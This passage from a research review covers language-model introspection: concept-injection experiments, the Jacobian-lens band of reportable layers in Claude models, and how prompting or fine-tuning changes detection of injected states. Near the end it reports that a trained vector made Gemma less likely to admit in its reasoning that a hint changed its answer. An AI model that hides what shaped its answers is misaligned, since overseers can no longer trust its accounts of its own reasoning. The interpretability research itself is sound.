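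The profile bears directly on which depths the model can describe only if the model reports the content of its state. A more relevant measure would then be how well the model identifies a concept after the injection has ended, plotted separately for each injection layer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues came closest to measuring this, but they did not inject into one layer at a time. Detection rates are the wrong measure for this purpose, as is how well the model names the concept while the vector is active.

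## Is there a band of layers whose contents the model can put into words?

Gurnee and colleagues studied the model's own states rather than states injected by researchers. They looked for activations that tend to make the model say particular words, and in Claude Sonnet 4.5 they found them in a band from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below the band, the Jacobian lens showed almost nothing meaningful, and above it the readouts mostly concerned the next word.

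If such a band exists, the model could still report a state that forms at 20% depth, because later layers can rewrite it as something the model can put into words. A state that forms above 92% depth would probably come too late to be reported, unless it affects the next word.

### The J-space

The Jacobian lens gives every word in the vocabulary its own vector at each layer, which is the direction that most raises the word's score on average over many texts. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so a combination of enough of them can reproduce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count only what a few of them can build:

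$$h_J = \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k$$

Here $v_i$ is the lens vector for word $i$, $S$ is a small set of words, and $k$ is usually at most 25. The J-space is the set of all vectors that can be built this way. The J-space part of an activation is the J-space vector closest to it, for example 5 times the "spider" vector plus 2 times the "legs" vector. The remainder is the rest of the activation.

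### Where the band begins and ends

Gurnee and colleagues examined 25 evenly spaced layers and compared five measures:

| Measure | First third | Middle band | Last few layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between layers | one block | a second block | a small third block |
| Match with the model's next word | near zero | rises slowly | jumps |
| Peakedness | near zero | high | falls |
| Persistence across tokens | near chance | high | falls towards chance |
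| Dimensionality | low | high | rises again |

Two layers count as similar if their lens vectors are arranged in much the same way. For example, "dog" might lie near "cat" and far from "tax" at both layers, with the distances between other words matching too.

Peakedness, measured as excess kurtosis, shows whether a few words stand out in a readout. It is 0 when the scores are normally distributed and about 95 when one word in a hundred scores 10 and the rest score 0.

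Persistence measures how often the top-ranked word stays the same from one token to the next, compared with how often it does when the positions are shuffled. A high value suggests a lasting topic rather than a reaction to each token.

Dimensionality is the share of the residual stream's dimensions needed to capture most of the variation among the lens vectors. When it is low, the vectors for different words point in similar directions.

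The five measures agree well, but they all depend on the lens. Similarity and dimensionality describe only the lens vectors, so they would be the same whatever text the model was reading. The low dimensionality of these vectors in the early layers also means the lens can't distinguish many words there, even if the activations contain them. Persistence may also result partly from the lens itself, because Ostrow and colleagues show that the lens is biased toward directions whose effect stays roughly constant across tokens. That bias alone wouldn't explain why persistence is high only in the middle layers.

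The band's borders are approximate. The layers examined were about 4% of the model's depth apart, which makes the transitions look sharper than they are. In some other models, the change was more gradual. Gurnee and colleagues say they chose the upper border partly after the fact and have no principled definition for it.

### Ambiguous words

A test with ambiguous input gives better evidence that something changes at about 38%, because its main measurement doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", Gurnee and colleagues filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' input vectors, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from country B towards country A:

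$$s_\ell(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\ell(\alpha)-h_\ell(0)) \cdot (h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0))}{\lVert h_\ell(1)-h_\ell(0)\rVert^2}$$

The value is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, it rose smoothly with $\alpha$ in the early layers, so a mixture with 40% of A scored roughly 0.4. From about 38% depth, the activation stayed close to one country until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then switched abruptly to the other. Even the most ambiguous mixtures usually ended up near one of the two countries, but which one varied from sentence to sentence.

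The model therefore seems to settle on one reading at about the depth where the lens starts to work, though this doesn't show that it can report that reading. When the input was unambiguous, the lens also showed the country's name well below 38% depth. It may only have been picking up the input word, but the early layers are evidently at least partly readable.

### Which part of a concept reaches the answer?

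*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes the band as the layers where readouts make sense and edits along the lens vectors are effective. The edits are more important as evidence for self-reports, because the model may not use everything the lens can read.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the model said it. They then exchanged the amounts of "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations:

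$$h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The matrix $V$ contains the two lens vectors, $c$ holds the amount of each in the activation, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the activation contained 6 units of "Soccer" and 1 of "Rugby", it would contain 1 unit of "Soccer" and 6 of "Rugby" after the swap, with everything else unchanged. The model said "Rugby" after this swap.

This is expected, because the lens finds directions by their effect on the model's words. A harder test used concept vectors made without the lens, by Lindsey's method of asking the model to talk about a word. Gurnee and colleagues split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, or about a quarter of its length. They then swapped concepts using one part at a time.

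They did the same for questions with an unspoken intermediate step. For example, to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

| What the experimenters swapped | Target word reached the top five | Answer to the two-step question changed to match |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
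| J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the naming test, the experimenters rescaled both parts to the same size, which enlarged the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The 59% and 5% therefore compare how effective the directions are, not how much each part contributes at its natural size.

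The naming result also follows partly from the design of the experiment. The J-space part contains whatever most promotes particular words, so the remainder can do little to promote the target. Holding the target's lens coordinates fixed limits the remainder further. If the experimenters did so up to the last layers, they more or less fixed the word's output score.

The two-step questions don't have this problem, because the model never says the word that the experimenters swap. The remainder does much better there, at 28%, but nearly all of its effect disappears when the experimenters hold the unspoken concept's lens coordinates fixed. So it seems to work mainly by causing later layers to rebuild the concept in the J-space. This is good evidence that the model reasons with the J-space part, and it makes the naming result more believable.

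### Carrying the content to a later answer

Gurnee and colleagues also injected concepts over the user's message in a version of Lindsey's experiment. When they injected the lens vector for "lightning", the model named lightning when describing the injected thought, but not earlier in its reply. The J-space part of a concept vector worked nearly as well as the lens vector, while the remainder produced few correct reports even at several times the strength. They measured how highly the concept ranked at the point where the model names the thought, which gives little evidence about whether the model noticed an injection.

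The model has to carry the concept from the user's message to its reply, and it seems to do this mostly through a few attention heads. Gurnee and colleagues picked the 1% of heads in the band that copied lens vectors most strongly and faithfully. Switching these heads off reduced the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while switching off the same number of random heads in the same layers did not reduce it. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's top prediction on ordinary text at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

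The importance of these heads is compatible with the finding that replacing attention blocks in Gemma had little effect, because the answering token in Gemma already contained the injected vector.

The copying heads are concentrated in the first half of the band, roughly between 38% and 65% of the model's depth, so later tokens may find it harder to retrieve a state that enters the J-space higher up. But Claude Opus 4.1 could still name concepts injected about two thirds of the way up after the injection had ended.

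### Using a property without naming it

A model can use information that is absent from the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a short passage in which the grammar called for an adjective next. Before the passage, they asked the model either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech. When asked to predict the word, the model answered "unacceptable", so it had used the grammatical information, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. Adjective-related words did appear, at three positions in the passage, when the model was asked for the part of speech and answered "adjective". The same happened with the past tense.

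The passage was identical, so the difference must come from the question. The part of speech guided the next word in both cases, but its name appeared in the J-space only when the model was asked about it. A probe trained on grammatical labels might well succeed under both questions. Its profile would show where the model has the information and possibly where it uses it, but not whether the model is ready to report it.

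One objection is that the lens was only picking up the coming answer. Yan and colleagues describe its readout as an expectation over the words the model is likely to produce, and "adjective" was about to become one of them. A test with line lengths answers this objection. In eleven passages with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet 4.5 had to do one of three things:

- When it continued the text, it broke the line at about the right place, but almost no numbers appeared in the readout.
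- When it had to state the line's length, numbers appeared. In one passage the model answered "46", and exchanging the forties for the sixties changed this to "65".
- When it had to give only the first letter of the number, numbers appeared at even more positions, although the model never wrote one. The same exchange changed the answer from "F" to "S".

The numbers in the last task can't be the answer the model is about to give, so the model seems to bring the count into the J-space whenever a further step depends on it. Exchanging numbers in the J-space didn't move the line breaks, which is unsurprising because it held hardly any numbers to exchange.

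A word can also appear in the J-space without being used for the task. While Sonnet 4.5 worked with Spanish passages, "Spanish" appeared about equally often in the readout for every task. The experimenters swapped it for "French" only at the tokens of the question. This changed the language the model reported for the passage, and the famous author it named changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. It could still pick up the language from the passage itself, and it did so when continuing the text but not when reporting the language.

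The border between tasks that need the J-space and tasks that don't is not clear-cut. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest lens directions, except those for words the model was about to say. In the most extensive version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero, while multiple-choice answers and judgments of sentiment hardly changed. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which tests recall of simple facts, fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, although Anthropic's summary for general readers lists such recall among the things that don't involve the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

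### "Nine" before "seven"

The J-space can also hold the steps of a calculation that the model never writes down. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to work out $3^2 - 2$ while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the fragment "ook" in "crookedly", the readout showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" at higher layers, and then "seven" at even higher ones. In the final layers it switched to "edly", the next piece of the word being copied. The answer almost never appeared in the readout when the model wasn't told to think about the calculation.

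Claude Opus 4.5 showed a longer sequence on $(4 + 17) \times 2 + 7$, this time while outputting the answer. The number 21 reached the top of the readout at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 followed about 8 percentage points deeper, and 49 reached the top only in the final layers. Patching activations confirmed that each number affected the result at the depth where it reached the top.

These readouts show that a calculation can take up most of the network's depth. If 42 forms at about 79% of the depth, a later token can fetch it only in the top fifth of the network, above most of the copying heads. In the copying task the model never writes "seven", so if it were asked about it afterwards, redoing the sum might be easier than retrieving the number. Gurnee and colleagues measured what the lens could read during the copying but did not test what the model could say about it later.

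### How much fits in the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many lens vectors are active at once by reconstructing each activation from more and more of them, until adding another improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. The count was near zero in the first third of the network and about 25 in the band. Together, these vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions explained.

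Those 25 are not all separate ideas, because one word can bring in several related ones. After the model had read only "shark", its readout already included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When it read a list of 80 unrelated words, the readout included only about six of the words read so far at any moment across the whole band, and one or two at any single layer.

If self-reports depend on the J-space, its small capacity could prevent some of them. A state that the current task doesn't require, such as mild doubt about an earlier sentence, might be easy to find with a probe but never enter the J-space. Nobody has tested this for truth judgments or confidence.

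### What the lens may miss

Because the lens reads single tokens, "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. If the model uses one direction for the whole idea, swapping single words may miss it. This could explain some of the failed swaps, which occurred mostly where the original word was only weakly present.

A list of words also leaves out how the concepts are related. "Dog", "man" and "bite" could mean that the dog bit the man or that the man bit the dog. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tests whether the lens shows who fills which role, using pairs such as lawyer and judge, in Qwen 3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models. The paper applies the lens mainly at about 75% of each model's depth, a figure taken from the work on Claude. This is practical, but it assumes that the band lies at the same relative depth in other models.

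The lower border is the least certain part of the claim because the R-lens finds words in early layers. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) points out that the R-lens can change which directions stand out there, but uses the same activations and vocabulary. The border's position therefore depends partly on the lens. The ambiguous-word test still suggests a real change near 38% depth in Sonnet 4.5, but it doesn't show that the layers below contain nothing the model could put into words.

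### Is it a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace described in a theory of human consciousness. In this theory, we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, from which many specialised brain processes can read it. The researchers claim that the J-space functions similarly, and take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

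*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three separate invited responses to the paper. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the modern version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They also point out that a transformer lacks the feedback loops that sustain activity in the brain. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown the sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace that the theory predicts. Later results on ambiguous words partly addressed this objection.

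Patrick Butlin and three other researchers on AI consciousness accept that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with, but are less sure that these form one system. Some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with writing, through unrelated mechanisms. The lens would still group them together, because it selects anything with a broad effect on later words. The researchers find the evidence from the copying heads suggestive but inconclusive, since an average over many lens vectors could hide heads that carry only some of them. If the representations don't form one system, the band from 38% to 92% might combine several narrower ranges for different kinds of content.

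Nanda, who replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, thinks the case for some kind of working memory is overwhelming. He is not convinced of every detail of its structure, such as the layer band and the capacity, and suspects that some of these details won't hold in other models. In Claude, swapping an unspoken intermediate such as "spider" took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model works out the intermediate first. But on some of the Qwen prompts he examined, the two swaps worked about equally well, so the intermediate may have been little more than a proxy for the answer. He considers the comparison with a global workspace the least interesting of the paper's claims.

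A test suggested by Dehaene and Naccache shows that layers within the band can have different roles. Claude read a passage that implied France without naming it, and was told either to name the country or to name a different one. When the experimenters removed the lens vector for "France" from the band's later layers, the model became less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the early layers barely affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when told to name a different country. The model apparently needs the early representation to avoid the word and the late one to say it.

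## Can prompting or training make more depths reportable?

Most of the injection profiles so far come from models that were not trained to report injections and were asked about them in only one wording. Other wordings and further training can raise detection from near zero to almost 100%. It is harder to tell whether they also extend the range of reportable depths, because many of these experiments injected at a single layer or a fixed band of layers.

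### Prompts

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues combined four descriptions of the injection with six background options, including no document. The most relevant document explained how later tokens can read stored keys and values, and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. In the 64-layer Qwen model, it raised the chance of "yes" after an injection from 0.3% to 39.9%, while the chance in runs without an injection stayed below 1%.

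The same document had the opposite effect in another model. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the "yes" rate in injected runs and the "no" rate in clean runs, so chance is 50%.

| Model, asked about an injected thought | No document | Introspection document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

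Llama's 37.9% means that an injection made it about 24 percentage points less likely to answer "yes", so its answer depended on the injection, but in the wrong direction.

When the researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model whether a concept seemed "particularly salient", every document helped, and meaningless filler text helped most (84%, versus 68% with no document). The injection covered the whole first message, including the document, so any document also gave later tokens more injected positions to attend to. This may explain why filler helped here, though filler did little when the question was about an injected thought.

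The researchers always injected at layers 21 to 42, so these results can't show whether a prompt makes injections at other depths reportable. With each document, the "yes" still became readable well above the injected layers and weakened just before the output. The prompt changed the signal's strength, but apparently not the layers where it formed.

Macar and colleagues found Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B less sensitive to wording. Both models still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives, when the prompt claimed that only 20% of trials had one. But asking "Notice anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment lowered detection and raised false positives, so vaguer questions don't help every model.

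### What chat training adds

Before chat training, Gemma claimed injections about as often on control trials as on injected ones. To find out which part of the training changes this, Macar and colleagues tested the published checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. Its developers first used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good replies. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows the model a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ to the same prompt and minimises

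$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives a reply, $\pi_0$ is that probability before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the chosen reply gains probability relative to the rejected one.

Macar and colleagues also ran their own versions of the training, which started from the supervised checkpoint and used 5,000 pairs of replies. All the results below are for injections at layer 25 of 64.

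| Training | Detection minus false positives | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Published supervised checkpoint | −11.5 points | 1.7% |
| Published DPO checkpoint | +9.8 | 3.5% |
| Own run: DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Own run: imitating the chosen replies | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| Own run: DPO with chosen and rejected shuffled | +0.6 | 3.6% |

The model began to separate injected from clean trials only when training contrasted good replies with bad ones. The topic of the replies mattered much less. The difference stayed above 8 points when any one of eight subject areas was left out, and training on multilingual examples alone gave 14.9 points. The negative scores don't necessarily mean that a model detects injections and denies them, because an incoherent reply counts as a failure to detect. A model that says yes whether or not there was an injection will therefore score lower on the injected trials.

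The last column changed much less than the first. Compared with imitating the chosen replies, DPO improved separation by 28 points but raised correct reports by only 2.4. Much of the change came from a drop in false positives to almost zero. This is compatible with a new ability to detect injections. It also fits the objection that a disturbance merely weakens a confident "No", since preference training may make the "No" confident. Gemma's gates, which favour "No", were also much weaker before chat training.

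Chat training can also suppress reports. Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised detection at strength 2 from 10.8% to 63.8% and false positives from 0% to 7.3%. In five models, preference training on replies that affirmed some functional counterpart to inner states also improved detection. Training on emotional phrasing greatly increased false positives, and training on hedged replies had no effect, so a change of style doesn't explain the improvement.

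### One added vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector and added it to the output of one of Gemma's MLP blocks in every run, whether or not they had injected a concept. They trained it on 400 concepts injected at layers 29 to 55 and tested it on 100 others. Adding the vector at layer 29 raised the rate at which Gemma detected injections by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate at which it both detected the injection and named the concept by 54.7 points, with no false positives.

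Detection improved over a broad range of layers, but naming after a prefilled "yes" improved only in a narrower band. The vector at layer 29 also helped with injections at later layers, and the injection profile kept roughly its original shape. In this case, training raised the rate of reports without changing which depths worked best.

The added vector is the same in every run, so it can't by itself show whether there was an injection. The rest of the network, which the training left unchanged, must supply that information. The earlier toy circuit shows how a constant can still help. "Yes" trailed "No" by 3 without an injection and by 1 with an injection of strength 2. Raising "Yes" by 2 relative to "No" in both runs leaves it 1 behind without the injection, so the answer is still "No", but puts it 1 ahead with the injection, so the answer becomes "Yes".

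The real vector contained a push towards "yes" that was prominent at layers 33 to 36. It also partly bypassed the usual circuit, since the main gate at layer 45 mattered less and features near the output mattered more.

The gains did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. When someone else had written Gemma's reply, the model detected this 36.3% of the time without the vector and 16.1% with it. Gemma also became less likely to state in its written reasoning that a hint had changed its answer. Macar and colleagues suggest that training on short, declarative answers made the model more assertive and less careful in assessing itself.

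### Fine-tuning at different depths

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025, *Steering Awareness*) fine-tuned seven chat models to report and name injected concepts by training small corrections to their weight matrices. They injected each concept about two-thirds of the way through the layers, at the last token of the prompt. On 121 concepts absent from training, Qwen 2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. Llama 3 8B's detection rate improved least, from 8.1% to 43.3%. No model reported an injection on clean prompts.

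They also trained and tested two of the models at four different depths:

| Injection depth | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44%, but 100% false positives | 35% |
| 50% | 98% | 35% |
| 67% | 95% | 88% |
| 83% | 100% | 77% |

The figures are best compared within each column, since Llama's 88% is twice its score in the main test. After training, most injections at 83% depth still led to a report, though only about seven layers remain in Gemma at that point and five in Llama. A shortage of layers therefore can't be the whole reason untrained models often fail to report injections near the output. More likely, their upper layers don't use the injected state to produce a report.

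Training did not make either model reliably detect vectors injected at 25% depth, even though three-quarters of the layers came after the injection. The vector may fade as it passes through the later layers. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also extracted each vector at the layer where they injected it, so the early vectors may have represented their concepts poorly.

The training lowered Gemma's score on the maths problems in GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%. Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the vector pushed towards a wrong answer, all five models tested gave that answer more often after the training than before.

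### Does the training transfer?

In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman fine-tuned Gemma 3 27B on injections at layer 42 of 62. They used strength 1 and stopped injecting before the model answered. Some prompts asked for arbitrary answers, such as "east" for an injection and "west" for none, so a tendency to say yes helped less. On new concepts, the model detected every injection with no false positives. A version also trained to name concepts did so correctly 84.6% of the time, and some of its errors were close, such as "perspicuity" for "perception".

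The version trained only to detect injections named the injected concept 2.6% of the time. Neither version became significantly better at thinking about a concept on request while copying a sentence. Thompson and colleagues also asked the models about properties of the injected concept, such as whether it was living, and told them not to name it. The version trained on naming sometimes named it anyway, replying "Popes" to one question. It also called spears "living". Thompson and colleagues conclude that reporting injections may have little to do with having a model of one's own mental states.

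The property questions used only six concepts each, and the model trained on naming had learned to reply with a single word, so it may have lost some ability to follow other instructions. The finding that detection did not lead to naming is more convincing, because the researchers tested it on a larger scale. It also fits the evidence from models without this training that detection and naming rely on partly separate mechanisms.

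### Learning from examples in the prompt

Examples in the prompt can teach a model to report properties of an injection without changing its weights. In experiments on five open models, the experimenters made an injection at one of three depths in each user message, and a scripted reply labelled the depth "early", "middle" or "late". The model then had to label the depth of a new injection that used a different concept. In Qwen3-32B, the three depths were layers 10, 32 and 54 of 64. The experimenters scaled each vector to the length of the activation and measured its strength in multiples of the strongest injection under which the model could still answer simple sums. This makes strengths more comparable across depths. In three of the five models, including Qwen3-32B, the injections exceeded that limit.

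With enough examples, all five models performed above chance, and Qwen3-32B was almost perfect. It also gave sensible labels to most layers that had not appeared in the examples, although it often labeled injections in the first seven layers "middle" or "late".

These results don't quite show that a model can report a state from every depth. After an injection at layer 54, later tokens can read its effects only in the last ten layers. The model could answer "late" because it detects no early or middle injection, and it might give the same answer for a very early injection that had faded. Adding messages without an injection, labeled "none", would test this.

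The same models also learned to label injections as low, medium or high in strength. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-32B were nearly perfect and gave sensible labels to strengths between those in the examples.

Asking directly about content is harder to interpret, because an injected concept makes its own name more likely. The experimenters instead told the models to double the answer to a sum whenever they sensed a particular emotion, and to ignore other injected concepts. Gemma-4-31B did very well with anger, joy, sadness and love, but poorly with fear and disgust. A vector for anger doesn't directly favour the doubled number, so the model must have used the content of the injection in a further step. But it may not have treated that content as an internal state, since a message written in an angry tone might have had the same effect. The experimenters plotted accuracy against the number of examples,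 not injection depth.

### An existing ability or a new detector?

Fine-tuning could in principle make almost any decodable state reportable by building a probe into the model and connecting it to the output. Fonseca Rivera and Africa show that, if ordinary activations follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the best test for a known vector $v$ is a linear score:

$$s = v^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)$$

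This detector has the same form as a linear probe. A report that depends on it is still accurate because of the state, so the state counts as reportable, but the report gives little evidence of what the model could report before training.

Their results suggest that fine-tuning did install something of this kind. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected vectors from other extraction methods 64 to 96% of the time if they pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the time if they pointed elsewhere. However, the training included random vectors as examples of no injection, so the model partly learned to ignore unfamiliar directions.

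Between layers 28 and 41 of the trained model, different injected vectors gradually turned towards a shared direction. The untrained model transformed the vectors about as predictably, but towards a direction that did not trigger a report in the trained model. Fonseca Rivera and Africa conclude that training redirected an existing computation. But that computation may only have passed the vectors to later layers, without detecting anything.

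The constant vector and the in-context examples are better evidence of an existing ability than fast learning is, because neither changes the network's weights. Thompson and colleagues' model converged in less than one pass through the training data, which they take as support for a latent ability. A control experiment could train the model to report an arbitrary property of its activations, such as which side of a random threshold they fall on. If it learned that just as quickly, the speed would show only that such detectors are easy to train into a model.

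Testing at depths not used in training would also help show whether training strengthens an existing ability or creates a new detector. Suppose an experimenter trains a model only on injections at 67% depth, and before training, its logits responded weakly to injections at 50% and not at all at 25%. If detection then improves at 50% as well, and depends on the same components as before, training has probably strengthened an existing ability. If it improves only at 67% and through new components, a new detector is more likely. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained and tested at the same depth each time, so their table doesn't show which happened.

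The best test for ordinary states would be to train a model on injected concepts and then change a state that arises naturally. In the Sydney example, the experimenter would patch in the state from a true sentence at different layers and ask the model whether it took the original sentence to be true. If the answers followed the patch at more layers after training than before, the training would have made a naturally arising state reportable at more depths.
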